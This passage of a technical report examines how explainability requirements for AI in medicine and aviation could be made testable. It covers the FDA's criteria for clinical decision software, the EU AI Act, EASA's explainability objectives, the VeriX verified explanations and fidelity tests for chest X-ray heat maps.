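| Words in the criterion | "basis" | "independently review" | "rely primarily" |
| Check | An inspector compares the labelling and output with the FDA's four items | 29 physicians look for a flaw in one case each, and all name it | 14 physicians handle 20 ordinary cases each, one of them flawed, and all reject the flawed recommendation |
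| Briefing | None needed | "Something may be wrong with these data" | No mention of flaws |
| Claim it supports, at 95% confidence | None about people | At least 90% can find the flaw | At least 80% reject the flawed recommendation |

As in the retinal example, the last test needs a limit on how many sound recommendations a physician may reject. The result also depends on what physicians are told beforehand. A physician who finds the missing days when told to look for a problem may still miss them at the end of a full clinic, so the software could make a review possible that physicians don't carry out in practice.

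### "Basis" and "rely primarily"

"Basis" can mean at least three things: the medical evidence behind a recommendation, the facts about the patient that led to it, or the model's calculation. In software that applies a published guideline, the calculation combines the evidence and the patient's facts in a way the clinician can follow. For example, the guideline recommends a drug for patients with certain test results, this patient has those results, and the clinician can check both. A neural network's calculation may not match the evidence and patient facts shown to the clinician. The clinician might see a sound description of the training data and a list of influential variables from a post-hoc method such as LIME, but the list could misidentify which variables influenced the network's output.

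That list might even satisfy the FDA, which faulted the mammogram software for not showing the key variables. But the FDA recommends no test of whether the variables shown are the ones the model used, so anyone who turns the criterion into a requirement should also require fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from FDA researchers that does not represent the agency's policy, goes further than the guidance on this point. It evaluates explanations of medical AI for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order.

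The "rely primarily" criterion is even harder to test, because the statute refers to what the maker intends. On a literal reading, the software does not fail this criterion just because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. An inspector can look for signs of the maker's intent, such as a button that accepts all recommendations at once, but no test with doctors can establish it.

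A test can measure how the software's recommendation affects a doctor's decision. The doctor decides, sees the recommendation and its basis, and then decides again. Suppose that, of the doctors who disagreed with the software at first, 60% switch when it is right and 55% switch when it is wrong. They can barely tell good recommendations from bad ones, so the basis isn't helping them. If the figures are 60% and 5%, they often follow the software but seem to have good reason to. A high rate of switching doesn't by itself prove over-reliance, so a requirement should cap the rate at which doctors switch to wrong recommendations. A cap is worth having because clinicians in experiments have followed faulty AI advice, but the statute gives no figure from which to derive one.

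### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes interpretability duties on high-risk systems rather than exempting software that is easy to review. These duties can cover software that analyses images. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that AI-enabled medical devices must meet both these duties and the EU's device rules.

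Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, and foreseeable risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe.

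Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. A team can test these abilities with the people concerned, as in the retinal example.

The wording on automation bias is weaker. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. A warning in the manual might meet this requirement, but clinicians who remember the warning could still accept a wrong referral.

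Articles 13 and 14 contain no acceptance criterion, but Article 9 comes close to requiring one. It requires the provider to test the system's compliance with the requirements in that section of the Act, which include both articles, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Read literally, this means a provider would need a measure and a threshold for whether deployers can interpret the output, much like the physician tests above. The thresholds could also concern only accuracy and similar properties, and the Act provides no example that would settle which reading is correct.

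### Standards and dates

Harmonised standards are meant to translate the Act's general wording into technical requirements that a maker can follow, but they were not ready in time. The European Parliament says it postponed the high-risk duties to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have to comply from 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation also clarifies a grace period in the Act, so some older systems may not have to comply at once.

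The European Commission originally wanted a conditional start date. According to Taylor Wessing, the final text has fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in 2028 even if the standards are late, unless legislators postpone them again. A maker that waits for a standard before choosing its measures could have little time to run trials with clinicians.

The legislators also rejected a proposal to move medical devices to the part of the Act where fewer duties apply directly, although they moved machinery there. The Commission could still reduce the duties for medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new power that lets it limit the Act's application where a sector's law already has equivalent AI requirements. Aviation regulators have drafted their own rules in response to the Act.

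### What authorised devices disclose

In the United States, image-reading devices and alarms are outside the exemption, so clinicians who use them cannot rely on the fourth criterion. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning-enabled medical devices. The principles call for makers to give the people who need it clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, the logic behind its outputs. They are not binding and set no thresholds.

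Even basic performance figures are often missing from the public record. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* audited the 168 machine-learning devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete public figures for sensitivity (the share of ill patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

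A clinician needs to know both a device's sensitivity and its specificity to interpret its output. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a device detects 18 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 98 healthy patients, and only about 16% of the patients it flags are ill. If its specificity is 99%, it wrongly flags about ten, and about 65% are ill. A flag should lead to quite different decisions in these two cases, and a clinician who knows only the sensitivity can't tell which case applies.

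In the same audit, 15.5% of the summaries (26 devices) reported the race or ethnicity of the patients studied, and 16.7% (28 devices) reported a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how the maker may modify the model after authorisation. Without such a plan, a hospital has less warning of which updates could invalidate its test results.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 audit, found even less information about patients. The study population's demographics were missing for 95.5% of devices, and a bias assessment was missing for 91.3%. The FDA recommends that developers seeking the exemption give clinicians such information to help them judge whether the data represent their own patients.

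The comparison is somewhat unfair to device makers because the audits used public documents, which the 2025 audit acknowledges may omit information that the FDA received. The labelling that a hospital gets may also contain more. But longer summaries might not help much. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers few ways to assess a device. A hospital can instead make the missing figures a condition of purchase and ask for separate figures for patients like its own.

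## Aviation: explainability objectives for certification, and explanations that can be proved

In aviation, a regulator approves a safety-critical system before anyone flies with it, so explanations have to serve the certifier as well as the pilot. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which contains nineteen explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19). They are guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects.

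EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This definition fills several slots of the requirement template, but not the measure or the threshold.

### Levels based on the human's role

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they take over from the user. The table lists the levels in the 2024 paper, along with the paper's examples.

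| Level | Role left to the human | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Decides and acts as before, with better information | A cockpit display that detects nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Decides and acts, with suggestions from the system | An assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to decide whether to use the suggestion |
| 2A | Oversees a system that carries out agreed tasks | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | What the system decided or did |
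| 2B | Works out a joint plan with the system | A virtual co-pilot on a single-pilot flight | Enough to negotiate the plan |
| 3A | Steps in only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B | None | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

EASA reasons that as a system makes more of the decisions, people know less about the logic behind them. Users therefore need more explanation as the system gains authority, until it operates without a user. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists an additional Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without any link to a decision.

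This scheme is weakest at Level 1A, where EASA assumes that the system does not change the pilot's work. Pilots with a good traffic display may look out of the window less and so rely on the display more than its classification suggests. A maker who claims Level 1A could check this in a simulator by recording where pilots look with and without the display.

A system's level also doesn't show how dangerous its failure would be. EASA rates that danger separately, using the assurance levels that aviation already applies to software, where level A is the strictest. For levels A and B, the 2024 paper initially rules out aircraft components trained on labelled examples. If a safety assessment put a taxiing network at level B, it could not be approved under that policy, however well its behaviour was explained.

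### Objectives for developers, certifiers and investigators

The first nine objectives mainly serve the people who build, approve, maintain or investigate a system. EASA expects to need them at every level, though how demanding they are depends on the system's criticality. This makes sense because even when a flight has no pilot, people still have to develop the system and investigate any crash.

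EXP-01 to EXP-03 require the applicant (the company seeking approval) to list these people and their expected expertise, describe what each group needs explained, and document methods that meet those needs. EASA wants the explanations to help at least to link inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. It mentions heat maps and local approximations as possible methods but calls its list illustrative.

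A lenient certifier could accept a document as evidence for all three. The applicant might write that certifiers need to detect unintended behaviour and that heat maps will meet this need, without showing that a heat map has ever revealed such behaviour. A stricter certifier could plant a fault in a copy of the model and require the applicant's engineers to find it with the documented method.

EXP-04 to EXP-08 require the system to give a confidence level for its output, monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits, and make the results available for recording. People can use these functions to judge when to doubt an output, but not to learn why the model produced it, so calling them explainability uses the term more broadly than usual. They may still improve safety more than explaining the output would.

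They are also easier to test. If a system reports 90% confidence, it should be right in about nine out of ten such cases, which an engineer can check on recorded data. The input monitor has to detect unusual combinations as well as extreme values. For example, every pixel in an image of a snow-covered taxiway may have a brightness found in the training data, even though the scene is new. The tester can feed the monitor snowy images and count the warnings, then feed it ordinary images and count the false alarms. EASA gives no figure for either count.

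EXP-09 requires a record of the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA's anticipated means of compliance, which are its suggestions for meeting an objective, are unusually concrete here:

- Recording starts automatically, no later than the system itself, and continues while the system operates.
- The data allow an investigator to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and to identify when cooperation between the system and its user broke down.
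- In an aircraft, the memory survives a crash and keeps its data for a long time without power.
- The applicant supplies tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse.

The last item addresses a problem from the staged exoskeleton accident, where investigators struggled with twelve columns of raw numbers. Inspection can confirm that the tools exist, but EASA also wants the data to be sufficient to reconstruct events accurately. The applicant could check this by injecting faults, as in the investigator's test for the turning assistant.

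### Objectives for pilots and controllers

EXP-10 to EXP-19 concern the people who use the system during operation, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. For each output relevant to the user's task, the applicant first has to describe the need for an explanation. The remaining objectives cover the clarity, relevance, level of detail, timing and validity of the explanations, and what users should do when the monitoring raises a warning.

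EASA gives a diversion assistant as an example, and the details here are invented. Fog has closed the destination, and the assistant recommends airport B over airport C because of the weather there. The table compares weak and strong evidence for three of the objectives. The sample sizes follow the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence.

| Objective | EASA's words | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
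|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-11 (clarity) | "in a clear and unambiguous form" | A designer reviews the display and finds it clear | 59 pilots each read one explanation, and all state its meaning correctly |
| EXP-12 (relevance) | "assess the appropriateness of the decision / action as expected" | The display contains the types of information EASA suggests | 29 crews each get one recommendation based on an outdated weather report, and all reject it |
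| EXP-17 (validity) | "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" | The applicant declares the explanations valid | In 59 separate cases, changing the stated reason changes the recommendation as the explanation implies |

None of these objectives sets a numerical requirement. The applicant must propose the measure and the threshold, and EASA then decides whether they are good enough, so two applicants with similar products could face different tests.

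EXP-11 is stricter than its wording suggests, because its means of compliance require the user to perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it. A designer's review can't show that users can do this, so the applicant should expect to test with pilots.

EXP-12 is the best of the three objectives because it describes something a crew can do. Its guidance suggests what an explanation might contain, such as the system's goal, the factors it took into account and the sources of its data. Two pilots may need to know, for instance, that their weather data comes from the same source. But checking that an explanation contains all of these items doesn't show that a crew can spot a bad recommendation. The test in the table does show this, provided it also includes sound recommendations and allows crews to reject only a few of those.

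EASA provides no means of compliance for EXP-17 and doesn't define "validity", which most naturally means fidelity. This gap is serious because a display could meet the objective on clarity and still mislead the crew. For example, the assistant might choose airport B because of a quirk in its training data while the display gives the weather as the reason.

Under EASA's objectives on level of detail, the applicant should consider the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's trust in the system. EASA observes that someone who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while someone who doesn't may ask for more. But a display that follows this pattern would give the least information to the people most prone to over-reliance. A safer design would show everyone a minimum of information, such as the age of the weather report, and let users adjust only the rest.

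The applicant also has to define when explanations arrive. If a system can lower the undercarriage, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, since this changes how the aircraft performs. In time-critical situations, EASA accepts that the explanation may come afterwards, too late to help the crew catch a mistake. The FDA treats a lack of time for review as a reason to deny medical software its exemption. EASA relies more on other safeguards, and its paper includes separate objectives for mitigating the risk that remains when a system can't be fully explained.

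Training can give pilots some of the knowledge of the system that they use to interpret its behaviour in flight. EASA calls this knowledge latent explainability. A forward simulation would test it well: after the course, pilots see a set of flight situations and predict what the assistant will recommend in each.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for rules on AI. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The title given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods EASA recognises as sufficient.

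The proposal keeps the main structure of the concept paper, and explainability remains one of its elements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it classifies systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements according to their safety impact. The main change is in status, since applicants would work with a common set of specifications instead of a paper that EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed.

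Slides by Waller, an EASA representative, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* outline a plan to move over-reliance from the ethics assessment to the guidance on human factors. This could make over-reliance easier to test, because an applicant would then more naturally study it with pilots in a simulator than answer a questionnaire about it.

These public descriptions cover the framework as a whole and do not show whether EASA reworded or dropped any of the nineteen objectives. Safety engineers need to know whether the new specifications add a means of compliance for validity.

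The specifications also need a link to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports a three-month consultation on the first proposal and says a second, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to each field. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference included the first proposal but not a second.

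The list also included a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Level 3 includes operations with no human user present, so explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators will matter more there.

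### Explanations that a solver can check

Proving an explanation is one strict way to show that it is valid. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a method that finds the parts of an input that are enough to hold a neural network's output steady, and proves that they are enough. The paper tests the method on a network that helps an aircraft stay on the taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, software crops it and shrinks it to 27 × 54 grey pixels, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline.

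Let *f* be the network and *x* the picture. Divide the 1,458 pixels into a set *A* and the remaining pixels *B*. The set *A* is a robust explanation if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ δ

for every picture *x*′ that has exactly the same values as *x* in *A* and differs from *x* by at most ε in each pixel of *B*. In other words, if the pixels in *A* stay fixed, no combination of small changes elsewhere can move the estimate by more than δ. For a network that assigns labels, such as types of traffic sign, δ is zero and the label must stay the same.

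The whole picture always meets this definition, so Wu and colleagues add a second condition. An explanation is optimal if every pixel in it is needed, meaning that freeing any one of them along with *B* would let the estimate move by more than δ.

For example, suppose a network has three input pixels. Changing a pixel from black to white changes the network's estimate by 1.8 m for the first pixel, 1.0 m for the second and 0.9 m for the third, and these effects add up. Let ε be 10% of the brightness range and δ be 0.2 m. Changing each pixel by at most ε can then move the estimate by up to 0.18, 0.10 and 0.09 m, respectively.

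1. Free the third pixel. The estimate can move by 0.09 m, which is within the limit.
2. Free the second pixel as well. The total is 0.19 m, still within the limit.
3. Try to free the first pixel too. The total would be 0.37 m, so this pixel has to stay fixed.

The explanation is therefore the first pixel. If the search instead starts by freeing that pixel, neither of the others can also be freed, because the total would be 0.28 or 0.27 m, so the explanation is the second and third pixels. Both explanations are correct and optimal, but they share no pixels. An engineer who sees only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the network relies on.

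VeriX first checks the pixels that affect the output least, which tends to produce smaller explanations. For handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 when the order was random.

In a real network the effects don't simply add up, so VeriX uses a solver called Marabou. For each pixel, the solver searches for a counterexample, which is a picture within the allowed changes for which the network's estimate moves by more than δ. If the solver proves that none exists, VeriX adds the pixel to *B*. Otherwise it adds the pixel to *A*, and the counterexample serves as a counterfactual explanation without further computation.

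The search is possible because the network consists of simple pieces. Each of its 30 hidden neurons adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. There are 2³⁰ such combinations, about a billion, but the solver can rule out most of them in large groups by calculating how high or low each neuron's sum can go.

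If the solver runs out of time on a pixel, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

### What the taxiing explanations showed, and what they cost

With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly marked the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. Some also included an empty area at the bottom middle of the picture. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. This is sensible, but the solver proved only that the marked pixels are sufficient, not why the network needs them.

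Wu and colleagues do not state the value of δ for taxiing, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate could move by ten centimetres or by two metres. An engineer should derive δ by taking the distance between the outer wheels and the edge of the taxiway and subtracting the estimate's existing error, which averages 0.82 m on the test pictures. In the six examples that Wu and colleagues show, the error ranges from 2 to 20 cm, so the network performed well on all of them. Explanations of its worst estimates would be more useful to a certifier.

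To measure the cost, Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on three taxiing networks with ε at 3%.

| Network | Average time per check | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 0.02 seconds | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 30 neurons | 0.09 seconds | 6 minutes 27 seconds |
| Convolutional network (a type common in image analysis) | 2.6 seconds | 2 hours 27 minutes |

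At this speed, explaining the convolutional network's outputs on 59 pictures would take about six days on one workstation. That is acceptable for certification but too slow to be useful to a pilot during taxiing.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which selects segments of an image without a proof. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit, while VeriX took 175. When the researchers pasted the segments Anchors had selected onto 1,000 other images, the label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. The comparison is unfair to Anchors, however, because VeriX's guarantee covered changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs, which are much milder than a new background.

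VeriX can also handle larger networks if the solver uses an approximate analysis. For a traffic-sign network with more than 100,000 neurons, producing an explanation took nearly two and a half hours. The guarantee still held, but the explanation was no longer optimal.

Wu and colleagues expect VeriX to scale as solvers improve. Better solvers won't remove the underlying difficulty, because the exact check is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Better Verified Explanations*, a 2024 follow-up to VeriX, also deals with neural networks in general. Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to analyse. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) does this with neural networks built as additive models, which a solver can search one input at a time. But a model that scores each pixel separately can't recognise a line across several pixels, so this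 approach suits tables of measurements better than taxiway pictures.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers one network, one picture and one choice of ε and δ, so each new picture needs its own proof. If engineers compress the network to fit the aircraft's computer, they have to repeat the proof on the compressed version.

The proof is also limited to changes in the pixels outside the explanation. A change in brightness, for example from different weather, would affect every pixel, including those that the proof holds fixed, so the theorem does not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that a modest change would not compromise taxiing. To cover such a change, the engineer would have to prove that the estimate stays within δ when all the pixels change together. Wu and colleagues also call the pixels in *B* "irrelevant", but the proof shows only that changes of up to ε don't matter.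 A larger change, such as a shadow that darkens those pixels by half, might matter a great deal.

A certifier therefore needs different evidence for different claims. The thresholds here are invented.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| With the explanation fixed, changes of up to 5% in the other pixels move the estimate by at most 0.5 m | A proof for each picture |
| The estimate is within 1 m of the true position in at least 99% of pictures | A test on 299 independent pictures with surveyed positions, without a failure |
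| At least 80% of certification engineers can use the explanations to find a fault | A test with 14 engineers, all of whom find a planted fault |

Wu and colleagues did not test the third claim or anything like it. They suggest that an explanation's size can be a rough proxy for its trustworthiness, because their smaller explanations looked more sensible. But a small explanation may still be a scatter of pixels that an engineer can't interpret. To plant the fault, another team could train the network on pictures in which a service vehicle stands beside the taxiway whenever the aircraft is left of the centreline. The engineers would have to discover from the explanations that the network responds to the vehicle, and a second group should try to discover this from only the pictures and the network's estimates.

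A pilot whose aircraft is drifting towards the grass has no time to study a map of 1,458 pixels, however rigorous its proof. A warning that the position estimate is unreliable, given early enough for the pilot to take over the steering, would be more useful. EASA covers such warnings in EXP-19.

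## Chest X-ray heat maps: testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Proving an explanation, as was done for the taxiing network, can take hours per picture, which is too slow for a busy X-ray department. A heat map takes far less computation. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that many large vendors of chest X-ray software already show radiologists where the software locates a finding.

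Suppose a manufacturer sells a classifier that detects pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. Its specification includes the requirement "the heat map shall show the region on which the finding is based". A radiologist will probably expect the map to mark the air. An engineer may expect it to mark whatever raised the model's score, which could be something other than the air. These two interpretations need different tests, and a map can pass one test and fail the other.

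### How a gradient-based heat map is made

A classifier gives an X-ray *x* a score *S*(*x*) for each finding. The simplest heat map uses the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how quickly the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The software calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network, then colours the pixels where it is largest.

Such maps are often speckled, so medical studies more often use Grad-CAM, which works on a coarser scale. *CheXseg* (2021) gives the formulas as applied to chest X-rays:

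1. The network processes the X-ray. Its last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each of which shows where one learned pattern occurs.
2. For each grid, the software calculates how much the score *y* would change with each of the *Z* cells, and takes the average as the grid's weight: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), summed over all cells (*i*, *j*).
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero: *L* = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ), summed over all grids.
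4. It stretches *L* to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

Suppose two grids have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with the values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and lights up. A cell with the values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, so it stays dark.

In Saporta and colleagues' study, *L* had 14 × 14 cells and a typical X-ray had 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide. The stretching blends the colours smoothly, so the map looks more detailed than it is.

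Other methods change the gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

None of these calculations guarantees that the marked region is the basis of the finding. A gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, and if the score is already close to its maximum, it may barely respond even to changes in the decisive region.

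### Which tests measure fidelity

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) describe a thought experiment in *MedicalPatchNet*. In an imaginary dataset, every X-ray with a fracture has the letter "R" and every X-ray without one has an "L". A network learns to read the letters. One explanation method correctly marks the letter each time, and another marks bones at random. If testers count how often the marks fall on a fracture, the random method scores higher, because it sometimes hits one by chance.

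That count measures plausibility. To measure fidelity, the tester has to compare the map with the model instead of with a radiologist's opinion.

| Test | What the tester does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Replaces what the model learned with random numbers and checks that the map changes | Fidelity (a minimum condition) |
| Deletion and insertion | Removes or restores the marked regions and tracks the model's output | Fidelity |
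| Repeatability | Trains the model again and compares the maps | Fidelity, but only indirectly |
| Intersection over union, hit rate | Compares the map with a region that radiologists drew | Plausibility |

### Randomising the weights

If a network's heat map still outlines the bird in a photograph after the network's weights have been randomised, the map can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, working layer by layer from the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step.

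The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every layer was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any model or training data.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately, a change that someone judging the maps by eye could have missed.

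In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, so a reader could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 images from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset, and tested eight heat-map methods. They set a good pass mark by measuring, for each method, the structural similarity of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained model. A method passes if randomising the weights changes a map at least as much as switching to a different X-ray would.

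Five methods failed on the pneumothorax data and two on the pneumonia data. Several results contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues:

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
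| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed in every study. The studies used different images and different pass marks, and either could explain the disagreement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the data matter. It tested methods on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. An image of a digit on a black background has little else for a map to highlight, so even a faithful map may look the same after randomisation.

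The choice of measure still matters for newer types of network, such as transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The similarity after randomisation was low, but one standard correlation measure gave a higher value than another.

Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows that the map depends on the weights but not whether it does so in the right way. For example, a program that used the weights to pick random pixels would pass.

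### Training the model again

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two models' maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. On the pneumothorax data, the most repeatable method, XRAI, scored 0.643 and the least repeatable scored 0.176. Two copies of a U-Net, a network trained on regions that people had outlined, scored 0.976.

A low score should worry a hospital whose supplier retrains the model every few months, because the maps may change even if the accuracy doesn't. But the two models may rely on different parts of the image, and then faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not agree across models.

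A high repeatability score can also be misleading, because a method that ignored the model would produce identical maps for every model and score a perfect 1. XRAI failed the weight test on both datasets, so some of its repeatability may come from insensitivity to the model. Any requirement that uses repeatability should therefore also include a test of fidelity.

### Deleting and inserting patches

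Deletion tests the map's ranking of image parts. The tester replaces the highest-ranked part with something neutral, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a neutral image and restores the highest-ranked parts first. The output should then rise quickly if the map is faithful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits both measures to Petsiuk and colleagues.

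Let *x*₀ be the original image, *x*ₖ the image after the tester has replaced the top *k* of *n* patches, and *f* the model's output. The deletion score is the area under the curve, here by the trapezium rule:

Deletion = (1/*n*) Σ ½[*f*(*x*ₖ₋₁) + *f*(*x*ₖ)], for *k* = 1 to *n*

The insertion score uses the same formula with the restored images. Low is good for deletion and high is good for insertion.

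In an invented example, an X-ray has four patches, which show a chest tube, the edge of a collapsed lung, the dark space outside the lung, and an empty corner. Doctors insert a chest tube to drain the air around a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on tubes will do well on patients who are already being treated. This model gives a probability of a collapsed lung of 0.90 for the full image and 0.10 for a blank one. The tube contributes 0.50 to the difference, the lung edge 0.20, the dark space 0.10, and the corner nothing.

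Two methods produce maps. The "tube map" ranks the patches tube, edge, space, corner. The "lung map" ranks them edge, space, corner, tube.

| Patches replaced | Output, tube map | Output, lung map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Deletion score** | **0.30** | **0.60** |
| **Insertion score** | **0.70** | **0.40** |

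The tube map's deletion score is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30. Random rankings would average 0.50, so the lung map is less faithful than a random one, even though most radiologists would prefer it.

Deletion and insertion agree here because the patches' effects are additive. When they are, the two scores always sum to the output for the full image plus the output for the blank one, a total of 1.00 here.

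Insertion and deletion scores can disagree when patches interact. Suppose the model outputs 0.90 if the image shows either the tube or both the lung edge and the dark space, and 0.10 otherwise. Ranking the patches tube, corner, edge, space gives an insertion score of 0.80 and a deletion score of 0.60. Ranking them edge, tube, space, corner gives 0.60 and 0.40. The first ranking has the better insertion score because the tube alone restores the output, while the second has the better (lower) deletion score because replacing the edge and the tube leaves neither condition for the 0.90 output met. Neither ranking is wrong, but a single ranking can't show that either condition is enough on its own.

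### The objection that deletion creates strange images

Chest X-ray models are not normally trained on images with blacked-out patches, so when a tester blacks one out, the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the patch mattered. The output may also rise. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black patch over the lung could look like a pneumothorax. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which deals with extremely large images, notes that masking sometimes raises the score and that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

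It helps to replace the patch with something more natural, such as a blurred copy of it or the same area from a healthy patient's X-ray, but the score then depends on the choice of replacement. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement and measures how much the scores differ.

Another reply is to also remove the marked pixels from the training images and train a new model, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. This procedure, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), resolves the objection but tests a different model from the one the hospital will use. The new model may also learn to rely on information the old one did not use.

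The most useful reply to write into a requirement is a control, in which the tester also replaces random regions of the same size and shape and counts only the difference in how far the output falls. If the output falls only because the altered image is strange, it should fall for the random regions too. The control isn't perfect, because a gap in the middle of the lung may be stranger than one in the corner, but it is easy to run and needs no new model.

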